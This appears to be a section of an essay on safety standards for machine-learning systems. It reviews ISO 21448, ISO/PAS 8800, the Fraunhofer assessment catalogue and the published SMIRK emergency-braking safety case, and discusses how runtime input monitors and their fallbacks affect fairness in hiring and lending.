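Car makers have long used ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448, an International Standard since 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The warehouse network's failure in the fog is of this kind because the camera, computer and brakes all worked as designed.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process set out in a draft of the standard. Developers specify the function, analyse its risks and look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the function and start again. They then test the hazardous situations they know about (verification) and search for ones they don't (validation). Finally, they estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter an unknown hazardous situation and decide whether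 that risk is small enough.

A monitor could be one of those changes to the function. Its maker would have to show that it works in known conditions, such as fog, and that the search for unknown conditions was thorough. A detection rate alone would not show the second. An assessor of an X-ray classifier could apply the same requirement by asking which unsuitable images the provider discovered only during testing. A provider that discovered none probably didn't search thoroughly.

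The process covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. It leaves the developer to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can contain requirements but needs less agreement than an International Standard. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an assurance argument, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. It also covers measures during operation and architectural safeguards, which would include a runtime monitor. It sets no general detection rate for makers to meet.

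### The Fraunhofer catalogue

Most uses in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, have no equivalent of an aviation authority. The assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, is more relevant to them because it isn't limited to one industry. The institute first published it in German in 2021. Under reliability, the catalogue treats estimating uncertainty as a separate risk area from robustness and catching errors.

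For each relevant risk area, the developer analyses the risk, sets criteria, describes the measures taken and argues that they meet the criteria. An assessor can therefore ask the developer to justify including or omitting an uncertainty estimate. The catalogue is voluntary, and a favourable assessment creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

| Document | Legal standing | Who checks | What the maker documents about a monitor | Number set? |
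|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second edition | Non-binding, but EASA can use it in a certification project | EASA | Domain limits, monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence, recording, user procedures | No, the applicant sets targets |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | The maker, and anyone it has to convince | Which triggering conditions the monitor handles, and the risk that remains | No, the maker sets criteria |
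| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | The maker, and anyone it has to convince | The monitor's part in the assurance argument | No general detection rate |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Voluntary guide | The developer or an outside assessor | Criteria and measures for estimating uncertainty | No, the developer sets criteria |

The last column is nearly the same in every row. Specialists who have worked on this for years ask makers to choose a number and justify it, so an assessor under the AI Act who does the same has precedent.

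### A published safety case with a monitor

Borg and colleagues give a practical example of such a defence. They built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator, and published its entire safety case. They followed ISO 21448 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York that requires 34 pieces of evidence about a learned component. SMIRK is a research demonstrator, and its developers stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

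SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from impact, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. If the monitor flags it as too different, SMIRK does not brake.

This is the reverse of the warehouse vehicle, where a flag causes a stop. Borg and colleagues wanted to prevent "ghost braking", in which a car brakes hard for something that isn't a person. They judged that a driver could do almost nothing about ghost braking but could still brake for a pedestrian the system had missed. A false alarm from SMIRK's monitor can therefore keep the system from braking for a real pedestrian. The monitor checks only pedestrians that the network has found, so it can't help if the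 network overlooks someone.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It learned from the training images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. The monitor flags an image if the mean squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004. The team chose this threshold so that the monitor would reject roughly as many images as there were outliers in the validation data.

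The monitor's input mattered a lot. The team first gave it the whole image, and it looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog but couldn't single out one strange object. They then gave it only the area around the supposed pedestrian. A maker who claims that one monitor recognises both unfamiliar weather and unfamiliar objects should have test results for each.

The simulator had eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The shapes represented objects that should not trigger braking. The developers used three of the figures and the cylinder. Engineers who had not worked on the model led the final test, which used a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. In the table, "false detections" include boxes that fit a real person badly.

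| Final test | Network alone | With the monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | 96.1% | 94.4% | At least 93% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | 0.18% | 3.2% | At most 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 0.21% | 0.015% | At most 0.1% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 metres | 0.13% | 2.3% | At most 3% |

The network alone exceeds the limit on false detections, but adding the monitor brings false detections well below that limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

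An assessor should question the last row because the results use a different limit from the original requirement. The requirement allows 1% of sequences to have more than one miss, while the results allow 3%, and one of these figures may be a mistake. The network alone meets both limits. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences have more than one miss, so the system passes only under the 3% limit.

Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for every false detection removed. The requirements limit the two kinds of error separately, so they don't require anyone to justify this trade-off. It might be justified if ghost braking is far more dangerous than missing an object, but the safety case would have to argue that.

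The construction worker accounted for 92% of the extra misses. Misses for this figure rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 67,600 images. For the woman they rose from 74 to 87, and for the child from 4,126 to 4,329, mostly at long range. None of the three figures used in development was a construction worker, so the monitor probably classed his clothing as unfamiliar. A novelty detector is supposed to reject unfamiliar inputs, but here that blocked braking for a man the network had recognised.

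Earlier tests had not revealed this. On the developers' own test set, which featured a casually dressed woman and a man in business casual clothes, the monitor added only 20 misses within 80 metres. Reviewers from the partner organisations had added a requirement that SMIRK recognise pedestrians regardless of appearance. The team analysed the results for children in detail, but the construction worker doesn't appear in its log of erroneous behaviour.

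Another design choice could make such false alarms worse, because SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly once the monitor has rejected it. One false alarm before braking starts can therefore cancel the braking permanently, even though the next image, a tenth of a second later, could have corrected the error. A count of missed images doesn't show how often this happens, so an assessor should ask for a count of whole approaches.

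Borg and colleagues also ran 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the original pedestrian scenarios, it always braked at the first opportunity and avoided a collision in all but two, where the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, too few to reveal a miss rate of about 4%. If the repeats counted as independent, the 26 shape runs without braking would support a ghost braking rate below about 11% by the zero-miss rule.

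The developers report several weaknesses. At close range, the monitor couldn't reliably distinguish cylinders from people, so they switched it off below 10 metres. They attribute the failure to a lack of close-up training images. The simulated scenes vary little and contain only what someone added, so the monitor never encountered a deer or a rolling bin. All pedestrians also had the same radar signature.

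SMIRK is still a good model for a technical file. The team published the threshold, the reason for it, the results with and without the monitor, and the breakdown by type of person. An outsider can find the problem with the construction worker only because of that breakdown. A provider who reported only the first three rows of the results table would appear to have a monitor with no serious drawback.

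### When there is nothing to stop

All these precedents depend on a system being able to reach a safe state, even if that means handing control to a driver or pilot. A system that scores loan applications or sorts job applications has no equivalent state, because if it withholds its output, somebody still needs an answer and the delay can do harm. For example, an applicant may lose a flat because the bank took three weeks to review a loan.

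Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from people who trained abroad. The monitor flags 30% of these, because the training data contains few careers like theirs, and 5% of the other 9,000. That sends 750 applications to human reviewers, 40% of them from people who trained abroad. The reviewers can read 100 a week, but the vacancies are filled after four weeks, so 350 applications go unread. If the reviewers choose which applications to read at random, 14% of the applicants who trained abroad have their applications go unread, compared with about 2% of the others.

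The unfairness comes from the fallback, even though the monitor may have been right each time it judged an application unfamiliar. An assessor should therefore ask for rejection rates and waiting times by group, much as Borg and colleagues broke down their results by type of person. The provider should also state what happens to an application that nobody reviews in time.

A flag can also influence the reviewer, who may read "unusual application" as a warning about the applicant, although it only describes the limits of the model. The provider could test this by giving the same applications to two groups of reviewers, showing the flags to only one group, and comparing their decisions.

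Measuring the remaining errors is harder in lending than in a warehouse, where anyone can look at an image and see whether it shows a person. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Suppose it approves 7,000 applications and refuses 3,000. It can count the bad loans among the 7,000 but not the good borrowers among the 3,000, so its selective risk covers only one kind of error. The bank could have experts review a random sample of refusals, or approve a small random share of borderline cases and track whether those borrowers repay. Without a check like these, an assessor should read "1% errors among accepted results" as a figure for approved loans only.

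EASA's objectives on monitoring inputs, recording the monitors' output and giving users procedures carry over easily because they don't depend on anything physical. Its remark that boundaries are easier to monitor in tables of values applies well to credit scoring, where many inputs are figures such as income and age. A lender therefore has less excuse than a car maker for not checking its inputs, though limits on each value will miss unusual combinations. Monitoring is harder for recruiters because CVs are mostly text.

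A loan decision can also wait a few seconds, so the system can run a large ensemble that would be too slow for a moving vehicle. Unlike the vehicle, the system can request more information. For example, if a job applicant's foreign degree triggers the flag, the employer can ask for a description of the course before a person decides.

Other parts don't transfer. Safety integrity levels and aviation's assurance levels concern physical harm and give no scale for an unfair refusal. A conventional backup is also less convincing, because a bank's old scorecard may rely on the same past loans that made the new model unreliable. A group missing from the new model's data will probably be missing from the scorecard's too. The assessor would have to ask how the scorecard performs on the applications that the monitor rejects, and the bank may never have had to answer that.
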